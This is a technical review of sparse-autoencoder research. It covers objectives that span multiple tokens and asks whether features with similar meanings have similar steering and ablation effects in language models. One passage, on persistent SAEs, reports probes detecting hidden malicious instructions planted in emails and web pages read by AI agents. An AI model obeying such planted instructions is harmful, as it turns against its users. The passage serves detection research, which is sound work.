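Since late 2025, researchers have tried several SAE training objectives that span multiple tokens, and most report gains over standard SAEs. These objectives would gain little if standard SAE features already captured what phrases and passages mean. The gains are therefore evidence that standard SAEs miss some of this meaning, but only if the tests measure meaning and not just how steadily a feature stays active.

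### Paying for the same feature at every position

Some properties belong to a whole stretch of text, such as being in English or being a character's speech. An SAE that treats positions as separate examples incurs a new penalty at every token where it records such a property. In the earlier miniature dictionary, the SAE dropped a faint trace of "happy" because recording it would have added a penalty of 2, while leaving it out added an error of only 1. If a trace of that strength runs through 20 tokens, the SAE drops it at each one, for a total error of 20. An autoencoder that could record the property once for the whole passage would incur a penalty of 2.

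By the same arithmetic, with a penalty of 2, recording the trace lowers the loss only where its strength exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If the strength varies around that value, the feature switches on and off. Its top examples would then share an obvious topic, but its pattern within each text would seem arbitrary.

Attention reads vectors at other positions, so a model can store information at one token and retrieve it at a later one. Single positions may therefore not be the right unit, even though an MLP reads only the vector at its own position.

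*Priors in Time* treats SAE training as a search for the most probable features given the activations. The sparsity penalty $R$ then acts as a prior, a statement of what to expect before seeing the data:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

where $z_t$ contains the feature activations at position $t$. The separate factor for each position is the independence assumption.

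When the researchers projected the real activation vector at one position onto the subspace spanned by the vectors before it, however, 500 tokens of context accounted for up to 80% of its variance, compared with about 22% for 500 unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Some of the difference probably comes from directions that all texts share, but the number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors also rose steadily as a text went on.

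An SAE that assumes independence across tokens can still learn features that stay active over many tokens if they help reconstruct the vectors. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with standard SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature became active, the model's later vectors stayed more aligned than usual with that feature's decoder vector. This lasted longer in natural documents than in text assembled from unrelated sentences. Adding the feature activations from earlier tokens also reduced the SAE's error at later ones, but only when those activations came from the same document. Standard features therefore point in directions that persist, but the SAE's activations capture only part of this persistence.

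### Agreement between neighbouring tokens

One remedy is to reward features for changing little from one token to the next. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that what a text is about changes slowly, while grammar and word choice change at every token. They designate 20% of an SAE's roughly 16,000 features as high-level and the rest as low-level. They train the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the full set to reconstruct it together. They use the Matryoshka SAE, an earlier design with the same layout, as a baseline.

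The new ingredient is a contrastive term. For $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, let $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations at the two tokens of pair $i$, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. The term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus a second version with the two tokens' roles exchanged. It is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those in other pairs. With two pairs, similarities of 0.9 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs give 0.37. Features that never changed would have a similarity of 1 everywhere and give 0.69, so the SAE can't satisfy the term by keeping its features constant.

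Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on the same two models and tested them on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Probes used the features at one token to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, or the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than the baselines at predicting the subject and the question, and about as well at predicting part of speech. Their high-level features carried the semantic information, and their low-level features could predict part of speech on their own. In the Matryoshka SAE, nearly all the useful information was in the high-level group, so dividing the features into two groups is not enough to separate meaning from grammar.

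The separation reduced accuracy only slightly. For Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for the ordinary SAE. But the separation did not make features easier to describe. Automated descriptions of the Gemma features scored 0.83 for all three designs, and for Pythia, descriptions of the temporal SAE's features scored lowest.

In Pythia-160M, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour raised accuracy at identifying the question by 11 points but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. Replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours lowered accuracy on subject by 7 points and on question by 10.

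These tests closely resemble the training objective. Two adjacent tokens almost always belong to the same question, so features that distinguish a token's neighbour from tokens in other texts will also help to identify the question and its subject. Adjacent tokens may not, by contrast, share the meaning of a phrase. In "he kicked the bucket last spring", a feature for death might first become active at "bucket", where the objective discourages it by rewarding agreement with "the". If the SAE learned this feature at all, it might place the feature in the low-level group, along with grammar.

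When the researchers joined unrelated texts, some high-level features stayed active after the subject changed. The researchers suggest that the model may retain the earlier context, but training the SAE to activate similar features on neighbouring tokens might also cause some of this persistence.

### Letting each feature find its own timescale

Instead of dividing the dictionary in advance, a persistent SAE learns how long each feature should last. The usual encoder produces an activation $a_j$ for feature $j$, and the decoder receives a running average of it:

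$$h_j^{(t)} = \gamma_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \gamma_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

With $\gamma_j = 0.3$, less than 3% of an activation's contribution remains after three tokens, whereas with $\gamma_j = 0.9$, 12% remains after 20 tokens. Training raises $\gamma_j$ only if carrying the feature forward helps reconstruct later vectors.

Most features were fast, and only a small minority lasted long. The slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. Slower features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones at nouns. This is another reason to suspect that Lan and colleagues' punctuation filter discards features that draw on many tokens.

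*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports no clear difference between the high-level and low-level groups of a temporal SAE in how long the model's vectors stayed aligned with each group's directions. This casts some doubt on the smoothness assumption, because a steady activation may reflect how researchers trained the SAE more than how long the model keeps the information.

In another test, Gemma-2-2B read records of AI agents handling emails and web pages, some of which contained hidden malicious instructions. The researchers trained probes at the end of the suspicious passage and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and standard SAEs detected the instructions best at first, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while probes on slow features kept more of the signal. However, a slow feature at the highest permitted setting, $\gamma_j = 0.999$, retains 70% of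 an activation after 350 tokens even if the model no longer represents the information. The researchers think the signal comes partly from this retention and partly from the same features becoming active again, though only the reactivation is evidence about the model.

### Separating the predictable from the new

*Priors in Time* takes the opposite approach and removes what persists before looking for sparse features. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into two parts at right angles:

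$$x_t = x_t^{\text{predictable}} + x_t^{\text{novel}}$$

A learned attention module predicts part of each vector from the earlier ones, and sparse features describe the remainder. Only the remainder has to be independent across positions, which is a weaker assumption than a standard SAE makes.

In "happy child", information about "happy" at the "child" position should fall mostly in the predictable part, because the model has already represented "happy" one position earlier. The sparse features could then describe what "child" adds, which might include a combined meaning that did not exist before the second word.

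The researchers report that the predictable part marks the boundaries between events in stories and correctly parses garden-path sentences such as "the old man the boat", which mislead readers at first. Existing SAEs had difficulty with both tasks. Both are better tests of multi-token meaning than subject labels, since the meaning of a garden-path sentence depends on how its words fit together.

The method gives up some interpretability in return, because the predictable part has a dense code with no short list of active features to read. The attention module also has about a billion parameters, while a persistent SAE with the same dictionary size adds about 16,000. A module that large might do some of the parsing itself. The persistent SAE rebuilt activations more accurately at an equal budget, though that comparison comes from its designers.

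### Averaging before encoding

The methods so far still produce features for every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* instead gives each turn in a conversation a single set of features. It averages the vectors over all tokens in the turn $T$ and trains an otherwise ordinary SAE to rebuild the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

Averaging changes which features are strong enough to record. Suppose that a turn has 20 tokens, and its vectors contain three kinds of feature:

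| Feature | Strength at individual tokens | Strength in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Brief but decisive | 10 at one token | 0.5 |
| Persistent | 1 at every token | 1 |
| Specific to one word | 4 at one token | 0.2 |

A standard SAE that can keep only one feature per position never records the persistent feature if every token also has a word-specific feature, even though every vector contains the persistent one. An SAE with the same limit, applied to the average of the vectors, records the persistent feature first but loses the brief feature, which is ten times as strong as the persistent one where it occurs.

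Such losses may be common for phrases, because attention only carries information forward. In "I would recommend this restaurant to anyone I wanted to punish", the last word turns praise into criticism. If the turn ends there, the model can represent the criticism at most at one or two positions. It can represent a meaning that is clear from the first few words at many more.

Averaging, however, does not require a feature to stay steady from token to token. The researchers point out that conceptual features often become active at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. A feature with strength 4 at five scattered tokens averages 1 over the turn, the same as the persistent feature in the table, but a rule that rewards agreement between neighbouring tokens would discourage each change in the scattered feature's strength. Temporal SAEs are therefore designed to find properties that change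 slowly, and turn-averaged SAEs to find properties that add up over the span.

### Completeness against detail

The researchers trained turn-averaged and standard SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a collection of about a million chat conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and they compared the 128 most relevant for each turn. For the standard SAE they ranked features either by the sum of their activations over the turn or by their single strongest one. Language models wrote the feature descriptions, summarised each test turn in 24 fields such as topic, tone and structure, and judged the results:

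| Test | Turn-averaged | Standard, by sum | Standard, by strongest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right text among ten | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| Comparisons won for completeness | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Similarity to the summary | 0.663 | 0.647 | 0.617 |

Standard features therefore identify a text better, and turn-averaged features describe its general character more completely. The second result depends on the test, however. The language model that wrote the summaries had instructions not to quote or paraphrase the turn, which puts descriptions of particular words at a disadvantage. The judge's prompt also affected the result. In four versions of the comparison, turn-averaged features won between 49% and 83% of the time, and 49% is no better than chance. Their lead over summed standard features was only 0.016 when measured by similarity, which needs no judge.

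In an example that comes closer to multi-token meaning, a chatbot wrote, "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95," when the answer is 88. A turn-averaged feature described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" was active, but the researchers found no standard feature for the error. A nested SAE, trained on both single tokens and averages, also had features for wrong answers.

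No single token in that sentence is wrong, so a feature for the error would have to combine information from several tokens. But the researchers picked the example by hand, and a feature with this description could be responding to the type of puzzle rather than the error. If the chatbots in the training data usually got such puzzles wrong, nearly all the feature's top examples would contain errors anyway. Changing "95" to "88" and checking whether the feature stops activating would distinguish between the two explanations.

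The nested SAE also shows that a dictionary can accommodate whole turns with little loss of accuracy on single tokens. Its relative error on single tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for a standard SAE, while its error on averages was 0.116, compared with 0.355. The 0.355 figure probably exaggerates the weakness of standard SAEs, which never receive an average during training. A fairer test would average the standard SAE's reconstructions of individual tokens, since errors in different directions would partly cancel.

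### Predicting the passage next door

An average still contains traces of particular words and formatting, and an SAE trained to rebuild it has to spend features on them. *Beyond Token Scale* therefore compares three objectives for chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. The model processes two neighbouring chunks of one document separately, so neither can influence the other's vectors. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as their average vectors and $g$ as the SAE, the first two losses are

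$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \|g(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|g(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|g(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\Big)$$

Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk, which encourages features that represent the subject the two chunks share more than features that represent particular wording. Joint-Chunk does both, but can use only half of its features for the prediction.

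The researchers trained all three on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with a standard SAE and a temporal SAE as baselines. All five used the same billion tokens of text, dictionaries of 65,536 features and an average of 128 active features per input. In one test, the researchers used each SAE to find a passage's partner from the same document among 749 candidates. The two passages had few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the partner in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, the better baseline.

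The baseline's score is also far above the 0.7% expected from guessing. The researchers represented each passage by simply averaging the temporal SAE's features over its tokens, so those features evidently contain a lot of information about the whole passage. Cross-Chunk also had an advantage in this test because it was trained to predict one part of a document from another.

A second test used scientific papers from eight fields. It measured how many of a paper's nearest neighbours, judged by SAE features, came from the same field. It also used the neighbours' fields to classify papers from later years:

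| SAE | Neighbours in the same field | Later papers classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% |

The standard SAE and Mean-Chunk differ mainly in the order of operations. The standard SAE encodes each token and then averages the features, while Mean-Chunk averages the vectors and then encodes the result. Their scores are almost the same, so averaging a standard SAE's features recovers nearly all the information it would otherwise lose about a text's subject. The modest gain comes from predicting a neighbour.

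### Reasoning without its usual words

Subject labels can't show whether an SAE represents how the parts of a passage fit together. The most relevant test in *Beyond Token Scale* covers five relations between parts of a passage, including backtracking, which means revising a plan after an obstacle. For each SAE, the paper selects one feature per relation and tests it on new passages that keep the relation but leave out familiar cues such as "wait".

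Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cues, while the two baselines' features detected less than 5%. This is the largest difference in any of these studies, and it concerns a meaning that no single token carries. The result fits Ma and colleagues' earlier finding that many apparent reasoning features respond to a few inserted words.

But the test is harder for the baselines than for the chunk-level SAEs. The language model that wrote the passages removed general cues and the specific words that the baselines' features had responded to, but not whatever Mean-Chunk's feature relied on. For the opposite test, with cues but no reasoning, it kept the baselines' trigger words. The researchers defend this as realistic, since people searching for reasoning will encounter passages without the usual words. That is a good argument about usefulness, but to compare what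 the features encode, the test should remove each SAE's own triggers.

The researchers also combine the two tests by averaging the share of relations detected without cues and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. A feature that is never active would score 50%. The standard SAE scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, clearly above these baselines but not far above 50%. On the passages in their original wording, the temporal SAE detected the most relations.

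Using one feature per relation also limits the conclusion. A standard SAE might represent backtracking through several features, such as one for obstacles and another for alternatives, with none sufficient by itself. A small probe that combined these features could test this.

### Features that move between tokens

Averages discard the order of tokens. Multitoken transcoders, a design from Anthropic, keep the order by including attention in the feature itself. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, train them to predict a layer's output from its input over a whole text. Leaving out constant offsets, the prediction at position $t$ is

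$$y_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{j \le t} \Big( \sum_h c_{i,h}\, A^{(h)}_{t,j} \Big) f_i(x_j)$$

The encoder detects feature $i$ at an earlier position $j$. A weighted mixture of the layer's own attention patterns $A^{(h)}$ carries it to position $t$, where the decoder adds the direction $d_i$. Each feature has its own learned weights $c_{i,h}$. In principle, one feature could activate on "happy" and affect the output at "child".

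The researchers could interpret the attention patterns of many of the 100,000 features for an 18-layer model. One feature appears to follow sentiment in passages where a negative statement is about to be negated. Its output is positive until the reversal and negative afterwards. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single attention head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

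This is a different kind of evidence for looking beyond single tokens, because it concerns how information moves rather than how well a passage's subject can be recovered. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The transcoder takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that "child" receives information from "happy" but not why.

### Missing, noisy or rewarded by the test

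For broad subjects, the gains mostly suggest that standard SAEs hold the same information in a noisier form. Averaging their features over a passage matches Mean-Chunk in the test on scientific papers, and earlier activations improve the reconstruction of later tokens. Averaging could not restore information that was missing altogether. A single position may still be unreliable, as the flickering example suggests, so researchers who look at one token at a time can underestimate what the SAE has learned.

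Some of the reported gains come from tests that favour the kind of feature being sought. In the study of chunks, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were rated "high-level", compared with 17.2% of the standard SAE's. But the judge was told to count fixed phrases and named entities as surface patterns. A feature for "kicked the bucket" or "Star Wars" could therefore lower a dictionary's score, although such features are central to multi-token meaning. For a separate measure of interpretability, the language model that wrote the feature descriptions was told to summarise whole passages and not look for a trigger token. This puts features that respond to a particular word or phrase at a disadvantage.

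However, automated descriptions do not always favour steady features. They showed no advantage for temporal SAEs, and in Gemma-2-2B the slow features of persistent SAEs scored 0.79, while the fast ones scored 0.89. The bias comes from specific instructions and labels, so better tests could avoid it.

A measure that needs no descriptions gives a mixed result. The turn-averaged SAE paper traced how features in one layer influence those in later layers. The nested SAE accounted for the largest share of these influences, followed by the standard SAE and then the turn-averaged SAE. Adding a span-level objective therefore helped explain the model's computation, but replacing token-level features with averages left more of it unexplained.

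Some evidence suggests that standard SAEs miss particular kinds of meaning, mainly backtracking and perhaps factual error, but it is weaker than the evidence about subjects. There is hardly any evidence about phrases. The shortest chunks have 32 tokens, so averaging over a chunk is a poor way to find a phrase as short as "happy child".

A fairer test would keep the topic and vocabulary constant while changing the meaning, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", so that features that stay steady give no advantage. Researchers could give each SAE the same number of features and use the same simple probe to identify who did the biting in new sentences, including passive ones. They should test the standard SAE's features both at the final token and combined across all positions. If only the combined features succeed, the standard SAE spreads the meaning across tokens. If both fail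 but a probe on the model's own vectors succeeds, the SAE has lost the information about who bit whom.

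## Whether similar subspaces change behaviour in similar ways

A feature or subspace can capture what a phrase means without determining what the model does with it. Son and colleagues claim that similar subspaces interact similarly with language models. Testing this claim therefore requires interventions and a definition of "similar effect" under which the claim could be false.

### Measuring the effect of an intervention

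Suppose a model assigns probability $p_y$ to each possible next token $y$, and $q_y$ after researchers remove or add a subspace. A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y}$$

KL divergence is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the two distributions move apart, but it measures only the size of a change. If "happy" and "sad" each have a probability of 50%, an intervention that makes them 80% and 20% has a KL divergence of 0.22, and so does one with the opposite effect, which makes them 20% and 80%.

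To compare the direction of two effects, researchers can use the changes in the logits. Let $a_y$ and $b_y$ be the changes in token $y$'s logit when they remove subspace $A$ or subspace $B$ from the same text, each minus its average weighted by $p$. The similarity of the two effects, averaged over a set of texts $C$, is then

$$E(A, B) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_y p_y a_y b_y}{\sqrt{\sum_y p_y a_y^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_y p_y b_y^2}}$$

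This is a cosine that gives likely tokens more weight, and it is −1 in the example. Without the weights, thousands of tokens with almost no probability could determine the result, as they did for Bricken and colleagues' two features for a journal abbreviation. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half of $\sum_y p_y a_y^2$, so it measures the size of the change, while the cosine measures its direction.

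If the claim is true, pairs of subspaces with similar meanings should have a higher $E$ than pairs that match them in everything else that could matter, such as dimension, strength and shared words. Similarity of meaning has to be measured independently of the activations, for example by asking people whether one phrase can replace another.

### Why similar geometry is not enough

SVCCA, RSA and principal angles leave out the later layers, which can change how similar two features' effects are. For example, the decoder vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8. If the later layers triple the second number, the effects are (3, 3) and (3, −3), which are at right angles. If the later layers ignore the first number, the effects are exactly opposite. Vectors at right angles can also have the same effect, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do if the later layers use only the first number.

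Even a single feature can have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For many texts that activated a given feature, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the model with and without the feature, and took the difference between the logits. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the SAE's error out of the comparison. Removing a feature always subtracts the same decoder vector, scaled by the activation, but few features changed the logits in a consistent direction across texts.

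The amount of variation depended on what the feature does. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects confined to a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Features linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had mostly scattered effects. A copying feature helps predict a different word in each prompt, so its logit changes should vary even if its function stays the same. This is a reason to compare two subspaces within each text before averaging, as $E$ does. Averaging each subspace's logit changes over all texts first could hide the effects that two copying features share.

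Some of the difference between facts and operations could come from how Hoang and colleagues selected the features. They took the factual features from a procedure that selects features by their effect on the answer, but began their search for the operation features with ones that were active just before the answer.

### One grammatical feature, many languages

Grammar provides some of the clearest evidence that features with a shared meaning can also have shared effects. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and the multilingual model Aya-23-8B. They found features that represent concepts such as number, gender and tense across many languages. When they removed only these shared features, the accuracy of classifiers for the concepts fell to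 near chance across languages. They also used the features to change the grammar of the models' translations.

The drop in the classifiers' accuracy is evidence about what the activations contain, and the translations are evidence about what the model writes. Both results support the idea that a concept plays a consistent role across languages, even when they express it with different words and endings. However, the languages share features, so the experiment tests whether one feature has similar effects in different languages, not whether two similar subspaces have similar effects. Grammatical number and tense are also often expressed in a single word.

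### Anger and weddings

An experiment in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, by Conmy and Nanda at Google DeepMind, comes closer to multi-token meaning. It started from an existing steering vector for GPT-2 XL, the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and on "Calm". The tokenizer splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger", neither of which means anger. At "ger", the most active feature in the layer-20 SAE was an anger feature, which contributed 16% of the total feature activation.

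Conmy and Nanda added this feature's decoder vector to prompts beginning "I think you're". They measured how often the continuation contained angry words and how much the vector damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text. For the same amount of damage, the single feature produced angry words more often than the full steering vector did. So a feature found at the last piece of a split word had an effect that matched the whole word's meaning. The measure of anger was crude: it counted words such as "idiot" but missed a continuation that began "you're a fool". The strongest results also required about 30 times the feature's normal activation.

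The method worked less well for a sentence. The steering vector for weddings was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Most of the features active in the first sentence were easy to interpret, and many responded to single words such as "about" or "constantly". A few responded to more than one token, such as one active after phrases like "talking about". But a vector made only from the interpretable features steered much worse than the original.

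Including three to five features that were active in the second sentence but not the first improved the result considerably, though their labels did not explain why subtracting them helped. Removing two features for spaces from the original vector also improved it. Features' apparent meanings thus predicted their effects for one split word, but much less well for a whole sentence.

### Features for stories

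The largest effects come from features that researchers selected using whole passages. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story. Language models rated 13,530 texts from 1 to 5 on agency (characters who act and experience), event sequencing and world building, and the average of the three ratings was the text's narrativity score. For each SAE feature in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers averaged the activation over all tokens in each text. They kept the features whose average had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity.

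They then took 394 other texts that people had rated for how story-like they were, and removed these features at every position except the start-of-text marker. Prediction error rose more for texts with higher ratings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 between the increase and the ratings. When they removed random sets of the same number of features, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.07.

The stories the models wrote changed too:

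| Average change in rating | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B: agency | −1.86 | −0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B: event sequencing | −1.40 | −0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B: world building | −1.27 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: agency | −1.53 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: event sequencing | −1.20 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: world building | −1.03 | −0.05 |

When the models had to choose the right ending for an English story, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 9.1 points more than removing random ones in Gemma and by 6.4 points more in Llama. On science questions, removing the selected features did no more damage than removing random ones. In Gemma, removing the selected features also lowered accuracy on stories in Russian, Chinese and Hindi, although Liu and colleagues had selected them using English texts.

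The random sets match the selected ones only in the number of features. Most features in a dictionary are rarely active, while a feature whose average activation tracks narrativity across thousands of texts is probably active often. Removing it would then change more of the vector, regardless of what the feature represents. A fairer control would match activity as well. But activity alone is unlikely to explain why the damage rose with narrativity and did not extend to the science questions.

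Some of the selected features also appear to have little to do with stories. One Gemma feature, automatically described as "punctuation and sentence endings", had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Stories may have distinctive punctuation, or the feature may encode more than its description covers, as may the features that Lan and colleagues' punctuation filter removes.

Liu and colleagues also divided the features into groups according to which of the three ratings they tracked best, and removed one group at a time. In Llama, where the groups are of similar size, the ratings of the stories changed as follows:

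| Group removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (416 features) | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
| Event sequencing (414) | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building (381) | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency group lowered the event rating more than removing the event group did. If different meanings had separate effects, each group would mainly lower its own rating. The rating changes for any two groups have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, so the groups differ mostly in the size of their effects. This may be partly because the ratings overlap, since a passage without characters has few events to put in order. The experiment is good evidence that a large group of features affects storytelling, but weaker evidence that finer differences in meaning predict differences in effect.

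### Features with the same label

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) compared features with similar meanings more directly. It confirmed that some Llama Scope features steer Llama-3.1-8B as expected. With a coffee feature turned up, for instance, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

Over 150 features across the model's 32 layers have automatic descriptions that mention coffee. Five of these are in layer 18, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". For each of the five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted its description better than the other four. If the descriptions were accurate, each list should activate its matching feature more strongly than the others. This happened for only two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance.

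Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the description "references to coffee", but were active on different words and changed the output differently. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

The label was wrong, because a feature for "coff" does not mean coffee, and the feature's effect fits what it responds to. The example therefore counts against using automatic labels to measure similarity in meaning. It is not a counterexample to Son and colleagues' claim, because it does not show whether features that do share a meaning have similar effects. The three features are also in different layers, and Ronge and colleagues found that steering in late layers generally had little influence.

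The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Steering with a tennis feature changed the favourite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis at 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, the output mentioned coffee at a coefficient of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6. Two subspaces might therefore seem to have different effects only because researchers applied them at different strengths. These examples are individual continuations generated with one random seed, so some of the changes, such as baseball to soccer, might have occurred with any small disturbance.

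### Detecting a concept and producing it

A larger comparison suggests that even an accurate measure of what a feature detects may not predict the feature's effect on behaviour. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It scores each method on detecting a concept in text and on steering the model to write about it. Detection scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1. For steering, a language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

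| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the SAE feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than either SAE method. Whether two directions are active on the same texts is therefore a poor guide to whether they change behaviour in the same way. However, the direction trained for both detection and steering did well at both.

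*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) explains this gap by distinguishing features that mainly analyse the input from features that mainly affect the output. It also proposes an efficient way to find the ones that steer well. For example, a feature that is active on "United" might do little except raise the probability of "States". Grouping features by their top tokens would put it with "joined" and "combined", even though its effect would place it with the names of countries.

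Son and colleagues selected features by their top tokens, so their groups are alike in what they detect but may not change behaviour in similar ways. As Ronge and colleagues point out, Templeton and colleagues found that how active a feature is predicts the effect of removing it much less well than an estimate based on the feature's influence on the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the benchmark in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that poor labels were much of the problem. They matched SAE features for Gemma-2-9B with the tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped features with little direct influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. The features then steered less well than prompting but nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that averaged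 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Jørgensen and Hansen found that the features were surprisingly good at producing the concepts in their labels, even without the filter for influence on the output. This supports a link between meaning and effect when people supply the labels. But the selection favours concepts for which the SAE has a well-matched feature, while the original benchmark started from a sample of automatic labels, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so the benchmark may underrate features with multi-token meaning in particular.

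### When a subspace works through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also have the expected effect through a part of the model that normally plays no role. Researchers first noticed this problem with activation patching, which Huang and Hahn also used on their blocks.

Imagine a model that has to output its input $x$, which is either 1 or −1. Its hidden vector is $(x, x, 0)$, and its output is the first number plus twice the third. The second number varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The third is dormant: it could change the output, but it is always 0. Now let researchers patch the direction $v = (0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the two. If $h_A$ is the original vector and $h_B$ the one from another prompt, the patched vector is

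$$h = h_A + \big((h_B - h_A) \cdot v\big)\, v$$

For an original input of 1 and another of −1, different interventions give:

| Intervention | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Patch the first number | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 |
| Patch the mixed direction | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Delete the mixed direction | (1, 0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Patch the second and third numbers together | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |

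Patching the mixed direction changes the output exactly as patching the first number does, although the model normally uses only the first number. The patch takes the difference between the prompts from the ignored number and writes it into the dormant one. Patching the whole plane reveals the problem because the output no longer changes, but deleting the direction does not reveal it because deletion also activates the dormant number.

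Something similar happens in GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John that Huang and Hahn also used. To answer "Mary", the model uses information about whether the repeated name, "John", came first or second. Researchers searched for a direction with this information in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had not included in the circuit for the task. Patching the direction they found reduced the correct name's lead by about 1.3 logits, while patching the entire MLP increased it by about 0.4.

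The MLP's output weights map about half of the direction to zero, and this half carried most of the information about the names' positions. Removing it reduced the patch's effect by about two thirds. The researchers also found a direction that worked in an MLP with random weights, which suggests that such directions can exist almost anywhere between the layers that produce a piece of information and those that use it.

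Researchers disagree about whether this should be called an "illusion". Some of those who later built AxBench argued in 2024 that the technical definition of an illusion also covers explanations most people would accept as correct, and that the examples were artefacts of how the directions were trained and evaluated. The direction does change the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model.

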